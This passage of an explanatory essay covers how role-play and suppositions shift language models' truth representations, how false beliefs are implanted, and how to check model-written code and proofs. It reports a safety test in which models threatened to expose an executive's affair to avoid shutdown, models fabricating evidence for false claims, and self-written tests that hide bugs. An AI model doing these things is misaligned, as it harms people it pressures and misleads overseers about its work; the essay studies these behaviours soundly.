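Longer conversations can have a much stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained a probe on the model's activations for both possible answers to yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then checked how the probe scored the answers at different points in a conversation.

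Lampinen and colleagues began with conversations in which a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few examples, their probe scored wrong answers as factual and right answers as not factual. One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the conversation called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both opposite-day conversations and ordinary questions, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both.

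The new probe also reversed in longer role-plays. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's scores barely changed for general science questions but flipped for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

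Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, so the model did not need to produce the conversation itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief, because a persuaded model would not switch beliefs at every turn.

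Stories had a much weaker effect. When the user asked for a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one, the scores for questions about the story's subject hardly moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one being tested, but still much less than in the role-plays. The model apparently separates the content of a labelled story from fact, but less well when it speaks as a character.

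The contrast between stories and role-play matters for Ruyant's proposal that chatbots should speak openly as fictional characters. Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether an openly fictional speaker would affect the model like a story or like a role-play. They used only two stories and a handful of conversations, so the contrast needs to be replicated. They also measured activations after giving the model the answer, so they could not show that the changed activations caused the changed answers.

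The results cast doubt on using truth probes to warn of false outputs. A company might want a probe to detect when its chatbot has joined in a user's delusion, but in a long conversation about the delusion, the probe could score the false claims as factual.

### Implanted beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character and left the model to infer the character's beliefs. A prompt that argues for a particular falsehood can have a larger effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the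 same number of ordinary web pages.

Both methods caused a standard truth probe to score the false fact as true and the real one as false for all but the most absurd claims. They also led the model to use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

When Slocum and colleagues had a second model point out contradictions in a debate, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Models held claims that contradicted basic knowledge less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

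The prompted models show that a high probe score is not enough for belief in any demanding sense. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found signs of disbelief with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. It translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words they point towards. When the prompt of Qwen3-8B contained a false fact, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared much more often than usual. The model sometimes went along with the fact, but when it did, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt.

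Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, placing the assumed fact before each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts in its prompt without mentioning their source 86% of the time in simple tests, up from 9%. The count of words for falsity was no higher for these facts than for true ones. Ordinary models evidently don't fully treat claims in a prompt as true, but training can make them do so.

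### What a probe counts as true

Language models can represent truth within a story much as they represent truth about the world. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement, including empirical facts, definitions and facts within fiction such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A high probe score can therefore indicate that a statement is true only within a work of fiction.

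The same probes failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In these cases, they ranked true statements above false ones only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a probe trained on all these situations together did well in each of them, so the model still contained the information, even though the ordinary probes did not detect it.

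If a role moves the activations into a region where the probe works poorly, a small change in the probe's score may not mean a small change in what the model represents. This is a problem for the finding that role-play is shallow. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes for each of their fine-tuned models, but they did so using plain statements outside the role, which only partly solves the problem.

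Familiarity also affects how well a model separates fiction from fact. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models by placing 100 untrue statements before a question about a real fact (*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*). Some of the statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". After reading the statements with made-up names, models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Familiar fiction generally caused fewer of these rejections, presumably because the models had learned that Bikini Bottom belongs to a cartoon.

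Probes may also track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it fits what came before. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this possibility and use "belief" only as shorthand for probe scores and behaviour together. Keeling and Street, writing before these experiments, thought it plausible that models have degrees of belief but found the evidence inconclusive. The new results add evidence that models represent something close to truth, but they don't show that this representation affects a model's behaviour the way belief affects ours.

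The models in these studies are also smaller than today's leading ones, and larger models seem to change more. Lampinen and colleagues found little change over a conversation in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, more in the 12-billion version and most in the 27-billion one. Character training also changed Llama 3.3 70B more than the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Role-play may therefore have a larger effect on how current models represent truth than these experiments suggest.

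### Certain and uncertain words

Even if a model represents how strong its evidence is, it may choose words that don't match. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with short stories. In one, a toy is hidden in a red, green or blue box. It "has to" be in the blue box if the other two are ruled out, but only "may" be there if just the red one is. Eight models had to choose between "has to" and "may".

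The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 95% of the time, and the worst, Qwen2-7B, 51%. Qwen2-7B got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time, whereas random guessing would do so 25% of the time. It must have given the same answer to both versions nearly every time, whatever the evidence. All the models did better when the right answer was "has to" than when it was "may".

Li and colleagues tested only the models' answers, not their activations, and newer models would probably do better. But a model that overuses "has to", as these did, presents guesses as established facts. Role-play makes such words even harder to interpret, because when a model playing a detective writes that the butler must have done it, "must" expresses the detective's certainty.

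### Whether models only tell stories

According to Bottou and Schölkopf, only narrative necessity decides what a language model writes next. The experiments with historical characters are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view, in which truth plays no part. When playing Darwin, the model claimed that the aether exists, as the story required, but its activations still largely represented the claim as false, and it usually withdrew the claim after one mild objection.

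A defender of the view could reply that a good storyteller needs to know the facts. Lampinen and colleagues cite work suggesting that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. On this account, representing truth is another way for a model to get better at continuing a text. The representation may well arise this way, but it still means that the model represents truth as well as plot, and developers can train it to rely more on that representation, as they do when they penalise wrong answers.

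The evidence also supports the persona selection model's distinction between an author who is mistaken and one who makes a character wrong on purpose. A model that plays Darwin and argues that the aether exists has the right answer available, but writes something else because the role requires it.

Signs that models have something like beliefs slightly weaken Mallory's fictionalism. The reversals found by Lampinen and colleagues support it, because a belief that changes with each speaker in a script hardly counts as one.

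A false statement that a model makes in character is therefore poor evidence of what it would say out of character. After a long conversation, the model's answers are least reliable on the topic of the role-play, so asking it to drop the role may not be enough. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without the story, is safer.

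## How a premise changes what an analysis shows

A prompt can shape an answer without giving the model a character to play. If a user writes "Suppose the bridge stays shut until June" and asks how the local ferry company will do, most of the reply will depend on that supposition, whether or not it turns out to be true.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. The following argument is valid:

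1. If the bridge stays shut until June, the ferry company will make a profit this spring.
2. The bridge will stay shut until June.
3. Therefore, the ferry company will make a profit this spring.

If engineers reopen the bridge next week, the argument will still be valid, but it will be unsound and give no reason to believe the conclusion. An analysis that assumes the closure can establish only line 1, the conditional claim. Someone who asserts line 1 has to defend the link between the closure and the profit, but is not committed to the closure itself. The conclusion can be asserted without the condition only once somebody has established line 2, perhaps by asking the engineers.

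Most analyses deal in probabilities. Let A be the closure and C the profit. Suppose that C has a probability of 0.9 given A and 0.3 otherwise, and that A has a probability of 0.2. Then

> P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)
>
> = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

A reader who takes 0.9 as the chance of a profit overestimates it by a factor of about two. If the analysis covered only the closure, and nobody estimated the 0.3 chance of a profit without it, the overall chance could be anything from 0.18 to 0.98. A careful study of an unlikely case is therefore little help in predicting what will happen.

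### What is true under a supposition

Nobody who supposes that a bridge is shut adds that the river is still there. The model has to fill in such things, much as readers do with novels. David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treats a remark such as "Holmes was a detective" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes was a detective", and asks what makes the longer sentence true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, set out three versions of it:

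- **Analysis 0:** a claim is true in a story if it is true in every world where someone tells the story as known fact.
- **Analysis 1:** only the worlds most like ours count, so real facts fill the gaps.
- **Analysis 2:** only the worlds that best fit the shared beliefs of the author's community count, so those beliefs fill the gaps.

Analysis 0 counts too little as true in a story. *Wuthering Heights* does not describe Heathcliff's clothes at his last meeting with Catherine, so on this analysis it would not be true in the novel that he isn't dressed as a circus clown. Analysis 1 seems to count too much as true, since it would make Donald Trump the winner of the 2016 election in the Holmes stories. On Analysis 2, the Sun goes round the Earth in a medieval tale that never mentions it. But the same analysis would make Nazi prejudices true in a novel by an opponent of the Nazis, because the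 people around the author held them. García-Carpintero argues in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that such disputes are only clashes of intuition until we have an account of what authors do when they write fiction.

A prompt that begins "Suppose that" works like the opening of a story, and the answer can depend on whether facts or shared beliefs fill in what the prompt leaves out. Say that everyone in town believes the ferry is running, but its only boat is under repair until July. An analysis based on the facts would show the ferry company making nothing from the closure, while one based on the shared belief would show a profit. A council planning for a closure needs the facts, while a novelist might prefer the beliefs. A model learned its background knowledge from what people wrote, so without current information it will probably fill the gaps with common beliefs.

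The reply may also mix sentences that depend on the premise with sentences that don't: "The bridge is shut until June. The ferry holds 200 people. Queues will reach the market square." Only the sentence about the ferry's capacity is a claim about the real town that would still hold if the bridge reopened, but its grammar doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Premises can also contradict each other. Watson's only war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. No possible world fits both, so Lewis's analyses would make every sentence true in the stories. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis prefers to split such a story into consistent fragments and count a claim as true if it is true in any of them. It is then true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder, and true that it is in his leg, but not true that it is in both. A long brief for a model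 may similarly include a bridge closure on one page and the normal timetable for buses that cross the bridge on another. The model might use the closure in its section on traffic and the timetable in its section on schools. Each section could be sensible on its own, but a council that combined them would be planning for a bridge that is both shut and carrying buses.

Lewis also explains how an invented case can teach us about the real world. We often have good evidence for something we have never put into words, and a story can prompt us to recognise that it is true. A supposition can do the same, for example by making a council realise that the town has only one route to the hospital. Lewis warns that this process can also spread error, because misleading evidence may leave people ready to accept "falsehoods that need only be stated to be believed".

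### How a supposition gets lost

People usually leave out the words "in the Holmes stories" because everyone knows that Holmes is fictional. Leaving out a supposition is riskier, as this made-up chain shows:

1. A user asks a chatbot to suppose that the bridge stays shut until June.
2. The chatbot replies, "In that case, the ferry company has a 90% chance of making a profit this spring."
3. A colleague summarises the reply as "The ferry company has a 90% chance of making a profit this spring."
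4. The council decides that the ferry no longer needs its subsidy.

The colleague cut only three words, which made no sense without the prompt. But the council relied on a probability of 0.9 when, on the earlier figures, it should have used 0.42. It would have been safer to write "If the bridge stays shut until June, the company has a 90% chance of making a profit", because a summariser who copies that sentence also copies the premise.

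Suppositions inside other suppositions are even easier to lose track of. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything. In the song, it is true that Dave boasts, but not that he is the best. Lewis admits he cannot explain why pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending. If a user asks a chatbot for a memo by an imaginary adviser exploring a worst case, a reader may remember that the adviser is imaginary but still mistake the worst case for the chatbot's forecast.

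The experiments in the previous section suggest that models can track such frames to some extent, but that training can weaken this ability. A developer could do this unintentionally, for instance by rewarding answers that sound direct.

### Why detail persuades

Models easily turn a supposition into a detailed story. Suppose the council shuts the bridge, the ferry company adds boats, commuters switch to the ferry, a café opens at the landing stage, and its rent pays for a new pier. If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole story is

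> 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Every step is likely, but the story is twice as likely to fail somewhere as to come true. Complete success is still more likely than any single way of failing. The chance of failing at the first step is 0.2, and the chance of getting past the first step and failing at the second is 0.16. A writer who always chose the most likely next event would therefore tell the success story every time, although it would come true only a third of the time. A language model at a low temperature setting could do something similar.

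Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because whenever two things are both true, the first is true as well. People often judge otherwise, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. When they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second answer.

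The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. This misreading also can't explain the results of an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Neither group saw the other's question, so the first group had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The average estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together.

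Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. If so, a reader of the ferry story will tend to judge each step by how well it follows from the last one, and forget that the earlier steps may not happen. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that a lawyer who guesses at a suspect's motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, even though the guess can only lower the case's probability.

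Later work shows that the fallacy is easier to reduce than this suggests. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* found that small incentives significantly reduced it, and that it became much rarer when people could discuss the question, especially in groups of three. It also becomes much rarer when people think about numbers of cases rather than probabilities, so a good way to check the ferry story may be to ask in how many of 100 similar towns the whole story would come true. But people who read a fluent scenario alone, with nothing at stake, are in roughly the conditions that produced the high error rates.

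### Premises inside questions

A question can also contain a premise without the word "suppose". "Why does salt make bridge cables stronger?" presupposes that salt strengthens them, and a direct answer would accept the mistake. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how often models challenge such premises. The study used about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge, and put each into five prompts. The mildest was a neutral question. The second expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third took it for granted. The fourth requested an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with evidence and citations.

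They compared six models with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. For two of the models, "without" means the least reasoning available. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. The table gives the share of replies that agreed with true claims and disagreed with false ones.

| Model | True claims, without → with reasoning | False claims, without → with reasoning |
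|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% → 75% | 45% → 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% → 70% | 55% → 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80% → 77% | 60% → 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74% → 74% | 63% → 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 83% | 72% → 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% → 86% | 69% → 74% |

With reasoning, the models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, and between 37% and 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The reasoning contained expressions of doubt in 57% of these replies. The model selected or misrepresented facts to support the claim in 43%, and made up evidence in about 12%.

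The results for articles are harder to interpret than those for questions. A user who requests an article in favour of a claim may want practice for a debate, and a model that writes one does not necessarily endorse the claim, but the article was still scored as a failure. Invented evidence is a fault even in a debating speech, though, and the models produced it almost only when asked for articles. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested these models in December 2025, so newer ones may do better.

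Challenging more premises can make a model less reliable overall. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on ordinary ones. The usual method extracts each premise and checks it, and weak checkers also reject true premises. This problem is easy to miss on test sets, where false premises are much more common than in real use. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypothetical questions contain a false premise, and that a checker catches 80% of these but also rejects 10% of the true premises. It will correct 40 users who are wrong and 95 who are right. The same checker would look much better on a test set with 500 questions of each kind, where it would correct 400 users who are wrong and 50 who are right.

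### Beliefs that the user states

A model can also correct a premise when the user only wanted it to keep track of what she had said. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues used the KaBLE question set to show that models often fail to acknowledge a user's false belief. A typical prompt is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models answered yes less often when X was false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier paper on KaBLE, covers 13 tasks, including ones about what other people believe and what one person knows about another's knowledge.

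*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested 18 ways of stating a belief on ten open models, using 500 true and 500 false claims. When the user wrote "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often for false claims than for true ones.

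Nguyen and Salim think the models answer the wrong question, namely whether X is true. In a sample of the models' reasoning, 43% of the texts mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, the models that checked it gave the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The prompt might have caused both the checking and the mistake, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" together, accuracy on false claims was

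- 48% with no extra instruction
- 37% when they told the models to check the claim
- 81% when they told them not to.

This is good evidence that the models can do the task but misinterpret it. It is not conclusive, because the right answer is always yes, so an instruction that merely made the models more agreeable would also raise the score. The multiple-choice format also prevents the models from confirming that the user said she believes X and then telling her that X is false, which may be the best reply in a real conversation.

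"I believe that", "suppose that" and "in the Holmes stories" all change what would make the rest of the sentence true. If a user says "I believe that X" and a model answers whether X is true, it has ignored "I believe that", much as the colleague ignored "in that case" in the ferry forecast. The models accept false premises from some users and refuse to record the beliefs of others, so they don't seem to be generally too trusting or too sceptical. Both errors come at least partly from losing track of what the user wants to know.

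### Choosing what to predict

A method can also contain an unstated premise. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts outcomes from records on child welfare, healthcare and job training. In the child-welfare case, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They need to know the risk if they do *not* step in, which Zhang and Coston measured by whether someone reports the child again within six months. But the records include many children whom earlier workers had helped.

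Suppose, for example, that 50% of a group of children would return to the hotline without help, but only 20% would with help, and that workers helped 80% of the group. The recorded return rate will then be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26. A program that predicts 26% matches the records, but the workers need to know that the risk without help is 50%.

In symbols, let X be what the records say about a child before the decision, Y the outcome, T = 1 if workers investigated and T = 0 if they did not, and Y(0) the outcome without an investigation. The expected value of Y in the records, E[Y | X], is different from the one the workers need, E[Y(0) | X]. A simple remedy is to train the program only on children whom nobody investigated:

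> E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This equation holds only if, among other things, the workers' choices among children with the same records were unrelated to how the children would have fared without help. If workers investigated when a caller sounded frightened, and the records do not mention the caller's voice, the children they did not investigate were probably safer and the program will underestimate the risk.

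Zhang and Coston varied how much the prompt explained, and another model judged 9,240 replies. The table shows how often the code targeted the outcome without intervention. They tested the six older models in August 2026, and the five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were available in September.

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
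| Task and data only | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Also describes how decisions affect outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Also gives target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models needed only a plain description of the setting. Without it, they usually predicted the wrong thing, except in the job-training case. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better there because that dataset is famous among researchers who study cause and effect.

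The newer models often described the problem without solving it. When they were given only the task and data, 57% of their child-welfare replies explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but included code that ignored this. Most of these replies warned that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention. The warning is an honest statement of what the analysis shows, but it is in the explanation, so someone who copies only the code will miss it.

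The models rarely reported their assumptions. When prompted to train only on people who had not received the intervention, the older models named an assumption in 2.4% of replies with suitable code, and the newer ones in 21.1%. A user who specifies a method may not know what it assumes, because many users copy methods from elsewhere. Models can name these assumptions, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in 29 of 30 child-welfare replies.

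Users may not notice such choices. Zhang and Coston cite a study from Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's preference in 86% of choices such as what to measure and whom to include. The researchers had assigned those preferences at random, so the agents had no good reason for them.

### Invented scenarios in safety tests

Safety researchers supply premises on purpose when they place a model in an invented scenario to see whether it will do something harmful. In a 2025 example, Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

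On one reading, the models were continuing a story. A threatened machine, a deadline and a guilty secret are typical of thrillers, and a model trained on many thrillers will predict blackmail as a likely next step. Anthropic raised the possibility that placing these details so close together may have encouraged the models to use them. If this is right, the result shows what models write when a text resembles a thriller, and is weaker evidence of what they would do in ordinary office work.

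On the other reading, the result is evidence of what the models would do in deployment. A deployed model also has only text to go on, and real inboxes contain affairs and plans to replace software. If such an inbox led a model to continue the text as a thriller, the model would send a real threat to a real person. The story reading therefore explains the behaviour but does not make it harmless. The risk depends on whether a real situation would prompt the same story.

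Under either reading, the test supports a conditional claim. Ignoring blackmail in other situations,

> P(blackmail) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail | such a situation arises)

The test estimates only the last term, using an invented example. If such a situation arose in one deployment in 100,000, and the model responded with blackmail 96% of the time, the risk in any one deployment would be about one in 100,000, but ten million deployments would produce about 96 cases. A headline saying that the model blackmails people 96% of the time would be badly wrong, and so would the conclusion that the test doesn't matter.

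In another version of the test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmails only when it thinks it is being tested, and suggests that tests which models recognise may understate how often they would do harm in real use. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and a character in a thriller would also think that the situation was real. The model could have written both the remark and the threat because the story had taken a dramatic turn.

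Experiments that change one thing at a time would distinguish the readings better. Researchers could keep the planned shutdown and the compromising information but remove the drama, for example by scattering the facts among hundreds of dull emails. A near disappearance of blackmail would support the story reading. They could also keep the drama but have the executive cancel the shutdown, which would remove the model's reason to act. If the threats continued, the model would probably be following the plot. If they stopped, the model would seem to be responding to its situation, though a good storyteller would also drop a threat that no longer had a motive.

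The most direct evidence would come from conditions close to real use. Researchers could take records of a model's actual work, change one fact so that a harmful act became useful, and see what the model did next. If it behaved as it had in the invented company, the view that it was only telling a story there would be much less plausible. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been playing a part would help much less, because it could answer in character too.

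## Generated code and a model's reports of its own work

People can test a program written by a model by running it, whether or not the model was playing a role when it wrote the code. But models also write code comments, descriptions of their changes and reports of how the work went, and running the program does not check whether these are true.

### What makes a program wrong

A program is incorrect if it does not do what its specification requires, but it is not true or false, because it is a set of instructions. Turner, a philosopher of computer science, points out that judging correctness requires both an account of what the program's instructions mean and an independent specification, because it involves comparing what the program does with what it should do.

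A specification can look like a description. If a drawing of a bridge shows three piers but the bridge has four, the drawing is wrong if a surveyor made it to record an existing bridge, whereas the bridge is wrong if an engineer made the drawing to tell the builders what to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's phrase that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing people build.

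A program can meet its specification and still fail its users if the specification does not capture what they wanted. The encyclopedia gives the example of an app that blocks nuisance calls. Its specification might require the app to keep a list of call centres' numbers, update it every few days and check each incoming call against it. An app that does all this will still let through calls from a call centre that changed its number this morning.

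### A function that passes its test

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that finds the median of a list, and the model writes this in the programming language Python:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the middle value of the sorted list, or the
    mean of the two middle values if its length is even."""
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The text in triple quotes is a description for human readers and does not affect the calculation. The last two lines sort the list, halve its length, round down, and return the value at that position. Python counts positions from 0, so for the list 3, 1, 2, the function sorts the values into 1, 2, 3 and returns the one at position 1, which is 2. The model tests the function on this list, and the test passes.

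For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns the value at position 2, which is 3. According to its description, it should return 2.5. It makes the same kind of mistake on every even-length list whose two middle values differ.

Whether the code or the description is wrong depends on what the user wanted. If she needs the ordinary median, the description matches her specification and the code is incorrect. If she needs a value that occurs in the list, the code may be what she wants, but its description is false.

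### What each check establishes

Programmers have several ways to check code, and success means something different for each.

| Check | What success shows | The median function |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | It does not crash on this input | Runs |
| Testing it | It gives the expected answers for the inputs tested | Passes on 3, 1, 2 but would fail on 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Checking types | Its results are always the right kind of thing, such as a number | Passes |
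| Formal proof | It has a stated property for every permitted input | Depends on the property |

A formal proof can establish the most about a program, and a single run can establish the least. Tests and type checks are harder to rank because a test shows a lot, but only about the few inputs it tries. A type check covers every input but shows little about each, so it would accept a median function that always returned 7.

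The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. If a bug affects a share q of possible inputs, and someone tests n inputs at random, the chance that every test misses it is

> (1 − q)ⁿ

If the median function is wrong on half of all lists, ten random tests will miss the bug only about once in a thousand tries. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random tests will miss it. But people and models usually pick their test cases by hand, and if they only choose lists with an odd length, even a hundred tests will miss the median bug.

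A formal proof covers every input, because it derives the program's behaviour from the rules of the programming language. An attempt to prove that the median function matches its description would fail at lists of even length. However, statisticians sometimes define a median as any value with at least half of the list at or below it and at least half at or above it. The function meets this definition for every non-empty list, so a proof that it does would succeed, but a user who wanted 2.5 would still get 3.

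According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Fetzer objected in 1988 that a proof about a program does not cover the physical machine, which may malfunction. Richard De Millo and colleagues had objected in 1979 that such proofs, unlike good mathematical proofs, are too long and tedious for readers to follow. One answer to this second objection is to have a computer check the proof, using a checker small enough for people to verify.

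### When a proof establishes something else

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results by an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with Lean versions of many of the proofs and a promise of more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used.

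About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post on how to interpret such code, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step, so a complete Lean version would have exposed the error.

But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the given statement, so somebody has to make sure that the statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The blog post gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it could pass.

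A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a proof can then succeed. If someone had accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof of only the case that Fermat proved in the 17th century.

Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than the manuscripts it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem. One manuscript's main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume it covers the main theorem.

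Checking the statement can itself be hard. Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry whose proof is famously long. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and the blog post Xena says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense if most errors in the definitions would make the theorem false, but a proof gives less protection against errors that would make the theorem easier to prove.

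Somebody also has to run the check. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author would not vouch for the work until the code had compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Tests that the model wrote itself

A long list of passing tests can be misleading when the same model wrote both the code and the tests. If the model misunderstood the request when writing the code, it will probably misunderstand it in the same way when writing the tests. It may also work out the expected answers by reading the code. For the median function, it could then write a test that expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. That test would pass and make the bug look like intended behavior.

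If programmers write a test before they write the code, they can watch the test fail, which is some evidence that it detects the intended problem. A test written for existing code usually passes the first time, which doesn't show whether it can fail.

A programmer can get the missing evidence by breaking the code on purpose. Suppose the programmer changes the 2 in the function's last line to a 3, so that it takes the item a third of the way along the list instead of halfway. The test on 3, 1, 2 still passes, because a third of 3 is 1 and half of 3 also rounds down to 1. The test is too weak to catch this error, but a test on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 would fail.

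Tests that a model writes for its own code are still useful. They can catch crashes and small mistakes when the model understood the request, and they can show programmers when a later change breaks something. The case against them is strongest when nobody reads the tests and people treat a pass as evidence that the model understood the request.

A person can instead write the tests and let the model write the code, or have a second model write the tests from the specification without seeing the code. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if it was trained on similar text. An expected answer from an independent source, such as a median worked out by hand, is better evidence because it does not repeat the original error.

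### Comments, change descriptions and readability

Ordinary tests don't check the description in triple quotes. If someone replaced it with "Return the largest value", the function would still calculate the same thing. The same is true of commit messages, the short notes programmers save with each change to say what they changed and why. A reader can compare the described change with the changed lines, but the reason for it, such as a customer's complaint, may not be in the code.

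Readability is part of a program's quality, not its truth, and running the code doesn't measure it. It matters because people have to understand a program to correct it.

Researchers and developers increasingly use judge models to rate these things. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, checked how closely such ratings match people's. They reused data from three earlier studies:

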